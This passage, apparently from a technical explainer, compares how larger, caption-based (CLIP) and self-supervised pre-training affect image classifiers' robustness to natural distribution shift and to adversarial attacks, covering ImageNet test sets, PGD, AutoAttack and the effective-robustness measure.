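# Does larger, multimodal or self-supervised pre-training improve robustness to natural distribution shift more than adversarial robustness?

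## Natural and adversarial robustness, and how a gain in each is measured

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers train it on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy on new images from the same source. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when the images change. Under natural distribution shift, the test images are unmodified but differ from the training images in scene, style or source. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, to make that particular model fail.

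Networks trained on very large datasets, on captioned images or without labels are often more robust to natural distribution shift. This doesn't establish that they gain as much robustness to adversarial attacks, and comparing the two gains takes some care because researchers measure them on different images and scales.

### ImageNet and the three kinds of pre-training

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which most papers use as their test set. A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on these unmodified images. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that is the field's usual baseline, has a clean accuracy of about 76%.

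Pre-training means training a network on a large dataset before using it for another task. Three kinds matter here. The simplest uses more labelled data. ImageNet-21K, for example, has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, and Google's internal JFT-300M has 300 million images. The second replaces class labels with captions. CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI, has one network for images and one for text. Training moves the numerical representation of each image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other images' captions. The third, self-supervised pre-training, uses neither labels nor captions. MoCo v3 learns by matching two altered views of the same image, and MAE (masked autoencoder) learns by filling in image patches hidden during training.

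These varieties of pre-training are hard to separate in practice. A CLIP model differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in the amount of data, the source of the data and the training objective, so we can't tell from a better CLIP score alone which of these differences caused the improvement.

A pre-trained network can become an ImageNet classifier in several ways. In zero-shot classification, the user writes each class name as text ("a photo of a lighthouse") and picks the one whose representation is closest to the image's, so the model never trains on ImageNet. Linear probing freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a linear classifier on its output features. Fine-tuning continues to train the network's weights on the target data. These three classifiers can differ in robustness even when they start from the same pre-trained weights, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

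### How the test sets came about

The table lists the test sets that recur in this literature. The last column gives the scores of a standard ResNet-50, as measured in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The same network scored 75.9% on the ImageNet validation set.

| Test set | Size | ImageNet classes covered | Source of the difference | ResNet-50 |
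|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 images | 1,000 | A repeat of the original collection process | 63.3% |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 images | 113 | Varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 17.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images | 200 | Selection of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images | 200 | Art, cartoons and other renditions | 35.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 images | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches | 23.0% |
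| ImageNet-C | 15 corruptions at 5 severities | 1,000 | Noise, blur, weather and digital effects added by software | 23.3 (1 − mCE, explained below) |

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of these. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate images from Flickr, from roughly the same years as the originals, and showed them in grids of 48 to crowd workers, who were asked to select every image of a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The main version of ImageNetV2 matches the selection frequencies of the original validation images. Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original set.

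The size of that drop depends heavily on how the images were selected. When Recht and colleagues sampled only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy fell by 3.2 points instead of 11.8. When they used the ten most frequently selected images per class, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three versions drew on the same Flickr pool and contained correctly labelled images. So a "natural shift" can be as slight as a different threshold for how often crowd workers select an image, and no one has fully described what changed.

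ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced photographs that deliberately vary the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. ImageNet-R tests changes in style. Its images, collected for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), came from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", and crowd workers picked out the ones that actually showed lighthouses. The original ImageNet instructions told workers to avoid drawings and paintings, so the standard training set largely lacks such images. ImageNet-Sketch similarly tests models on sketches. A web-scale training set may well contain cartoons and sketches, though, in which case a high score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch is weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar images.

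The images in ImageNet-A are called "natural adversarial examples". To build the dataset, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images for 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on them. They discarded an image if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each confusion between classes could appear and chose clear, single-class images by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 in the end. They estimated human accuracy on the dataset at about 90%.

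ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, selected once against ResNet-50, and every later model is tested on the same set. An adversarial attack, by contrast, starts afresh against each model and may change the image up to a stated limit. A large gain on ImageNet-A is therefore a gain under natural shift, though a slightly unusual one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found a "knee" in the results. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%), while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Some of the large improvements on this dataset therefore come from being a better model than the one used to select the images. The drop in accuracy also varies widely between datasets. It can exceed 50 points on ImageNet-A, whereas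 Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and others that puts the true drop on ImageNetV2 below 3.6%.

ImageNet-C belongs in a separate category, common corruptions. Software adds effects such as noise, blur and fog to the ordinary validation images at five strengths, and the corrupted images are the same for every model tested. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides the model's error rate on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averages the results over the 15 corruptions. A 1 − mCE of 23.3% for ResNet-50 means that it makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Papers classify corruptions differently. Liu and colleagues count them under "natural robustness" and also list ImageNet-Sketch as synthesized, so their overall averages combine types of shift that Taori and colleagues separate.

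### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Let $x$ be an image with correct class $y$, and let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about the image. An adversarial example is the image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ at which the loss is greatest:

$$x^{adv} = \underset{\hat{x}:\ \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ L(\hat{x}, y).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the set of permitted images is the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice, $\varepsilon$ caps the change to each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to 4, which most people would not notice. The $\ell_2$ norm instead caps the overall length of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model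 still classifies correctly after a specified attack with a specified budget.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard method. One run of PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the $\varepsilon$-ball around it.
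2. Run the model on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, that is, whether the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set. Under $\ell_\infty$ this is simple clipping: any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit, and no value may leave the valid range.
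5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations, and perhaps restart from other random points.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

For example, a pixel might have an original value of 100, with a budget of 4 and a step of 3. If the gradient is positive twice in a row, the pixel moves to 103 and then to 106, and clipping brings it back to 104. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

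Unlike ImageNet-C, an adversarial evaluation searches for a perturbation that makes the model fail. Random noise of the same size lowers accuracy far less, because random directions almost never align with those the model is most sensitive to.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD for defence, through adversarial training, which chooses the model's weights to minimise the loss on the perturbed images that PGD finds during training instead of on the clean ones. Adversarial training remains the most dependable way to raise robust accuracy.

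PGD and FGSM are white-box attacks because they use the model's gradients. A black-box attack either uses only the model's outputs or computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then applies it to the target. Perturbations transferred from a substitute are much easier to withstand, so robust accuracy under a transferred attack is not comparable to robust accuracy under white-box PGD.

### What AutoAttack adds

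An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists, so every reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a badly run attack overstates robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two problems with plain PGD.

One problem is the fixed step size. If it is poorly chosen, the loss plateaus after a few iterations, and running more does not help. Running an attack for 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence that it is strong.

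The other is the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein showed this on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. With the original scores, nearly all gradient entries were zero and PGD achieved little. After they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

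Their remedy for the step size, Auto-PGD, checks its own progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. Their remedy for the loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{h_1 - h_3},$$

where $c$ is the raw score of the correct class, $r$ the best raw score among the wrong classes, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ the highest and third-highest raw scores overall. The numerator is negative while the model is right and turns positive once a wrong class overtakes the correct one. The denominator cancels any rescaling, so inflated confidence no longer hides the gradient.

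AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using a DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes for up to 5,000 queries, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Users have no settings to tune, so they can't make a model look more robust by tuning the attack poorly. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models. They propose it as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

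### Effective and relative robustness

Robustness to natural shift is hard to measure because better models score higher on nearly every test. Recht and colleagues found that ImageNetV2 accuracy followed clean accuracy almost exactly along a line, roughly $1.11 \times \text{clean} - 20.2$ in percentage points. A model with 76% clean accuracy should therefore score about 64% on ImageNetV2, and one with 85% about 74%. If pre-training moves a network from the first pair of scores to the second, its higher clean accuracy accounts for the 10-point gain on ImageNetV2, so the gain doesn't show greater robustness.

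Taori and colleagues therefore subtract what clean accuracy predicts. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. To obtain $\beta$, they took models trained only on the standard 1,000-class training set, with no robustness technique, and fitted a straight line after converting both accuracies to the logit scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This scale stretches the ends, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%, and it gave the best linear fit. Where the shifted test set covers only some classes, they compute clean accuracy on those classes as well. This matters for ImageNet-A in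 particular: ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal photographs of its 200 classes, so 76% would be the wrong starting point.

Why should such a line exist at all? Recht and colleagues offer a toy model. Give every image a difficulty $\tau$ and every classifier a skill $s$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in test set $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, a classifier's accuracy on that set is

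$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+1}}\right).$$

When the accuracies on two test sets are transformed by $\Phi^{-1}$ (the probit scale, which is closely related to the logit), one becomes a linear function of the other. In this picture, all ordinary progress is an increase in skill, which moves a model only along the line. A model above the line must have something that a single skill number does not capture. The paper explicitly does not propose this as the true explanation, but the picture clarifies what effective robustness is supposed to detect.

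High effective robustness can still be useless. A technique that ruins clean accuracy lowers the prediction $\beta$ as well, and the model may land above the line while being worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues add relative robustness for this reason. If $f'$ is the model with the technique and $f$ the same model without it,

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

A worthwhile technique should improve both effective and relative robustness. Relative robustness compares a model with the same model without the technique. That comparison is easy to define for data augmentation but much harder for CLIP. Effective robustness is measured against a trend line fitted to models trained on ImageNet, which zero-shot models are not.

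### Comparing the two gains

Asking whether pre-training helps one kind of robustness *more* than the other means comparing two numbers on different scales. For example, suppose a hypothetical classifier has 76% clean accuracy and 63% accuracy on a shifted test set, close to what ResNet-50 gets on ImageNetV2. Better pre-training raises the shifted accuracy to 69% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, which closes 6 points of a 13-point gap, or 46%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the same change raises robust accuracy from 0% to 1%, which closes about 1% of a 76-point gap.

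The fraction of the gap closed is a reasonable common scale for natural shift, because people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and a perfect classifier should have no gap. But it is misleading when clean accuracy also changes. Suppose the pre-trained model had reached 80% clean accuracy and still scored 69% on the shifted set. The gap would be 11 points, and the share closed would drop from 46% to 15%. By the ImageNetV2 line, 4 extra points of clean accuracy should add 4.4 points on the shifted set anyway, so only about 1.6 of the 6 points gained there could be credited to robustness. The adversarial gap would widen from 76 points to 79.

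Gains in adversarial robustness are also hard to measure because models without adversarial training all fall to nearly 0% accuracy once the attack budget is large enough, and 4/255 is usually large enough. At that point the test can't distinguish a slightly more robust model from a less robust one, so a finding that pre-training made no difference may only mean that the attack was too strong for both. Accuracy can stay well above zero at smaller budgets. When Taori and colleagues averaged PGD accuracy over four small budgets, the largest $\ell_\infty$ one being 2/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 21%.

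The choice of budget can reverse the ranking of two models. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-152, one adversarially trained at 4/255 and the other at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, the first had higher accuracy at 4/255 (46.7% against 41.0%), but the second had higher accuracy at 8/255. Published studies disagree over whether transformers (the network design behind most recent large models) resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the two sides using different budgets.

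They therefore plot accuracy against $\varepsilon$. For each image, they use binary search to find the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Accuracy at a given $\varepsilon$ is the share of images for which this size is larger than $\varepsilon$, so one set of searches yields the whole curve. Where space is short, the curve can be summarized by the median of these sizes over the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

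In the invented example, pre-training might have raised that median by half, from 0.30/255 to 0.45/255, and a test at 4/255 would barely detect the increase. It would be just as misleading to treat "50% more robust" and "46% of the gap closed" as comparable, because the percentages measure different things and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can still make the model get 99% of the test images wrong.

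## What more training data did for 204 ImageNet classifiers

Taori and colleagues built their measure of effective robustness for a 2020 survey, in which they tested 204 existing ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, a testbed about 100 times the size of earlier ones. The survey includes models trained on larger datasets but none trained to match images with captions, because it predates CLIP.

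The paper sorts the models into three groups: 78 standard models, which set the trend line; 86 models with a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation; and 30 models trained on more data. These add up to 194, but the appendix labels 88 models as standard, which accounts for the other ten. The extra data came from five sources: a billion Instagram images, the 100 million images of YFCC, Google's JFT-300M, part of the OpenImages collection, and ImageNet-21K, the full version of ImageNet. Different research groups had trained these models, each with its own recipe, so the survey is much better at identifying which models are robust than at isolating why.

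### Gains on natural dataset shifts

Clean accuracy predicted the standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, most of those clearly above the line had extra training data, but they were not far above it on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Several ResNeXts (a variant of ResNet) trained on the Instagram images reached about 1.5, and EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a very large network, reached 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M was slightly below the line, at −0.23.

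NoisyStudent had the smallest remaining gap. A standard model with the same clean accuracy, 88.3%, would be expected to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, while NoisyStudent lost 7.5. Training on a vastly larger image collection therefore removed about an eighth of the expected drop.

The ResNet-152 has the highest effective robustness of the four, but it probably has no practical advantage on ImageNetV2. Its clean accuracy is 76.2%, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary ResNet-152. By the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, this difference lowers its expected ImageNetV2 accuracy by about 2.4 points, which is more than its 1.8-point lead in effective robustness. The Instagram models look better. The Instagram version of the ResNeXt-101 32x8d has a clean accuracy of 82.7% and an effective robustness of 1.6, compared with 79.3% and −0.3 for the ImageNet-only version. That implies a gain of roughly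 6 points on ImageNetV2, about a third of which is effective robustness.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. NoisyStudent and the ResNet-101 both used JFT-300M, but only one ended up above the line. Five of Google's BiT models, pre-trained on the full ImageNet, all had negative effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (between −0.3 and −1.4), although the best result came from training on 11,000 classes from the same collection. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter. NoisyStudent's training method fits that suggestion. Xie, Luong and colleagues ignored JFT's own labels in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019). They had a network trained on ImageNet label the images, trained a larger network on both sets under heavy augmentation, then repeated the process with the new network as the labeller. But their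 final model also differs from the ResNet-101 in size, architecture and augmentation, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

In a smaller study from the same summer, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) found that larger training sets and larger models both significantly improved robustness to distribution shift. They tested 40 models on the same natural shifts. Their paper is more optimistic in tone, but Taori and colleagues regard the two papers' conclusions as similar.

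Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions. The best model trained on more data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points, and Instagram models and NoisyStudent made up the top group. Several models trained on YFCC or the full ImageNet scored close to zero or below. Taori and colleagues had asked the Instagram dataset's creators at Facebook how many cartoons and paintings it contained but could not yet estimate the share, so part of the 29 points may come from familiarity with drawings. An adversarially trained network also made a large gain without additional images, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7.

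Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that a model can look robust simply because the clean test set doesn't match its training data. Its clean accuracy is then lower than its general ability would suggest, and so is the accuracy under shift that it is predicted to reach. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only clean test. When ImageNet was the only clean test, the models trained on CIFAR-10 looked more robust. When the prediction used both clean accuracies, the ImageNet models' effective robustness fell to 0.6 points.

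This objection is probably weaker for the larger-data models in the 2020 survey, because at least the Instagram models had a final round of training on ImageNet. But the gains on ImageNetV2 are only one or two points, so even a modest bias could matter. Checking for one would require a labelled test set drawn from the Instagram collection, which the testbed doesn't include.

### Experiments with less data

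Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data quantity by training models on subsets of ImageNet. In one experiment, they cut the number of images per class by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and trained a ResNet-50 on each subset, the smallest of which had about 40,000 images. In another, they reduced the number of classes to 500, 250 or 125, kept all the images in each remaining class, and compared the models on the 125 classes that every subset shared.

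Training on less data lowered accuracy on both the original test set and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies, so their effective robustness did not change. Adding images from the same source therefore had the same effect as any other way of making a model more accurate.

The paper gives two reasons not to extend this result to web-scale datasets. First, every subset contains the same kinds of photograph as the full training set, whereas a billion Instagram images add new kinds. Second, extra data may start to improve robustness only once clean accuracy is nearly saturated. The subsets are all smaller than ImageNet, and the Instagram collection is more than 700 times larger, so the experiments may have stopped well short of that point. They are evidence against the view that any increase in data helps, but they can't show whether a benefit from web-scale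 data would come from its size or its different source.

### What the correlations mean

The testbed also contains synthetic tests, including 38 corruptions and four PGD attacks. For every model outside the standard group, Taori and colleagues computed effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on the synthetic tests. The correlation between the two was $r = 0.24$ for corruptions and $r = -0.05$ for attacks.

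The second figure means that, among these models, unusual resistance to attack barely predicts whether a model will do unusually well on ImageNetV2. Defending a model against attacks is therefore unlikely to make it much more robust to natural shift. For example, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 averaged about 60% accuracy across the four attacks, nearly three times the score of an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.5 points.

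Extra training data could still affect adversarial robustness despite the near-zero correlation, because the correlation pools very different models. Adversarially trained networks gain a lot under attack and hardly anything on ImageNetV2, so including them could easily hide small gains on both among models trained on more data. Pooling hid this kind of pattern on ImageNet-R, where the correlation with corruption robustness was 0.35 over all the non-standard models but 0.76 among models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training.

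The narrow range of scores is another reason for caution. Nearly every model in the survey lies within about two points of the ImageNetV2 line. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error in a single accuracy is about half a point, so noise makes up a fair share of the differences the correlation is based on. The correlation between attack robustness and effective robustness also depends on the shift. It was −0.26 on ObjectNet but 0.30 and 0.36 on two sets of still frames taken from videos.

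### The exception: neighbouring video frames

Adversarial training did help on one kind of natural shift, the small changes between nearby video frames. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of short runs of frames that look alike to people. Clean accuracy is measured on one central frame from each run. Shifted accuracy counts a run as correct only if the model correctly classifies that frame and all of its neighbours, of which there are up to 20.

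On this test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness to the PGD attacks correlated with effective robustness on the two video tests at 0.84 and 0.70, respectively. This makes sense because scoring a model on its worst frame is a small search for a failure among nearly identical images. But that search covers at most a couple of dozen real photographs, so it is far easier to pass than a search over every image in an ε-ball.

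The gain usually came with a loss of accuracy. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.7 points less accurate on those of YTBB-Robust. The ordinary network is therefore still the better choice for classifying video frames, at least on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Among the models trained on more data, only NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness (2.4 and 7.4 points).

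### The larger-data models under attack

The survey's main text doesn't discuss how the models trained on more data performed under attack. An appendix lists average accuracy over the four PGD attacks for many of them, and for some architectures readers can compare an ImageNet-only version with one trained on more data. In the appendix table, "semi-supervised" means that another network labeled the Instagram images.

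| Network | Training data | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | Average accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 0.3 | 22.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 2.1 | 30.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 77.4% | 0.0 | 21.9% |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2% | −0.2 | 26.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | ImageNet | 79.3% | −0.3 | 25.4% |
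| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram, user tags as labels | 82.7% | 1.6 | 30.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram, semi-supervised | 84.3% | 1.2 | 23.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −0.8 | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Instagram, semi-supervised | 81.2% | 1.4 | 21.4% |

Gains in one kind of robustness did not come with gains in the other here. Training on JFT-300M raised the ResNet-101's accuracy under attack by 5 points but added no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Semi-supervised training on Instagram images made the ResNeXt-101 more robust to the natural shift but slightly less accurate under attack.

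These figures are not enough to determine which gain is larger. All four attacks use small budgets, and the appendix gives only the average across them. The ResNet-152's 8-point average rise is a total of about 33 points across the four attacks, and nearly all of it could come from the two weakest. Architecture also has a bigger effect than data. EfficientNet-B4, trained on ImageNet alone, averaged 37.1%, higher than any larger-data model in the appendix, while a VGG-19 averaged 16.5%. The appendix has no entry for NoisyStudent.

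Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested the same pair of ResNeXt-101 32x8d networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Instagram tags as well. The Instagram model was much more robust to natural shift, with 45.4% accuracy on ImageNet-A against 10.2% for the ImageNet model. Its mean corruption error was also lower, at 51.7 against 66.6. Under a white-box PGD attack with 50 steps, however, the Instagram model's accuracy was only 0.1%. With 10 steps at the same perturbation budget, it had seemed far more robust than the ImageNet model, with 34.4% accuracy against 0.0%. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 only from 55.7% to 47.9%.

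So the 10-step result reflected a weak attack. The budget was 6% of the image's largest pixel value, or about 15/255 for an image with a fully bright pixel, which is more than seven times the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget in the 2020 survey. This difference in budget reconciles the two sets of results. Instagram training may well have made the network slightly harder to attack at tiny budgets, where the survey found 30.1% against 25.4%, but that advantage disappears at the larger budget, where an adversarially trained network still classifies almost half the images correctly.

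Xie and colleagues tested EfficientNet-L2 with and without NoisyStudent training. NoisyStudent training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 49.6% to 83.7%, and accuracy under 10-step PGD at ε = 16 from 1.1% to 4.4%. They caution against comparing the attack results with those in other papers, because their network takes unusually large images (800 by 800 pixels) and vulnerability can grow with input size. They report no PGD run with more than 10 steps, and given Orhan's experience with 10-step attacks, even the 4.4% may be too high.

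## Why CLIP does well on natural distribution shifts

In the 2020 survey, even models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of only one or two points on ImageNetV2. CLIP, which OpenAI released the following year, was far above the trend line on the same natural shifts. Unlike the earlier models, it learned from captions and never trained on ImageNet's labels, and it also used different training images and a different loss. Later experiments tried to separate the effects of these differences.

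### How CLIP learns and classifies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. The terms included common words from English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes. So although they didn't use ImageNet's labels to train CLIP, they did search for the names of ImageNet's classes when collecting its data.

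At first they trained the model to predict the words of each caption. This was slow, so they switched to an easier task, which is to work out which caption in a batch belongs to which image. Each batch contains $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. An image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $u_i$, and a text encoder turns caption $j$ into a vector $v_j$ of the same length. Their similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(u_i, v_j)}{\tau},$$

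where $\tau$ is a temperature that the model learns during training. A small $\tau$ magnifies differences between similarities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$. Training raises both probabilities. For example, if an image in a batch of three has a similarity of 5 with its own caption and of 2 and 1 with the others, the left-hand fraction is $e^5/(e^5+e^2+e^1)$, or about 94%.

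To turn CLIP into a classifier, a user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the result through the text encoder. If $f(x)$ is the image representation and $g(t_k)$ the representation of the text for class $k$, the score of that class, as Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write it out, is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\cos\big(f(x), g(t_k)\big) = w_k \cdot \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{g(t_k)}{\|g(t_k)\|}.$$

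CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. This is a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, with weights $w_k$ that come from text instead of labelled images.

The wording of the text affects CLIP's accuracy. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. The template above raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text representations from 80 templates added another 3.5. The best model reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50.

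### The gain on seven natural shifts

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts from the 2020 survey: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. On average, a standard ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on these as on the ImageNet validation set. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average shifted accuracy shrank by up to 75%. The best CLIP model has the same ImageNet accuracy as the ResNet-101, so its advantage on the shifted sets can't be explained by higher ImageNet accuracy.

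Better-fitting class names can account for some of CLIP's advantage on the video datasets. Their classes are broader than ImageNet's, so an ImageNet model has to pool several classes. For "person", it pools baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, the only ImageNet classes for people. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the increase on a few datasets.

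Results also differ widely between test sets, which can't be seen from the average. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with standard classifiers of the same architecture. The table gives its results for a ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

| Test set | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/32, standard | ViT-B/32, CLIP |
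|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% | 71.2% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8% | 22.8% | 33.6% | 31.4% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 43.6% |
| YouTube-BB (video) | 50.1% | 56.7% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet-Vid (video) | 60.1% | 64.9% | 77.7% | 74.0% |

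CLIP training raises the ResNet-50's average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets by 9.4 points. Most of that gain comes from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The ImageNet-A gain overstates CLIP's advantage because the dataset consists of images that a standard ResNet-50 gets wrong. For ViT-B/32, the average gain is only 1.5 points, and CLIP is less accurate than the standard model on five of the seven datasets. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP beats the corresponding standard models on every natural shift except ImageNetV2, but their figures support this only for the ResNets.

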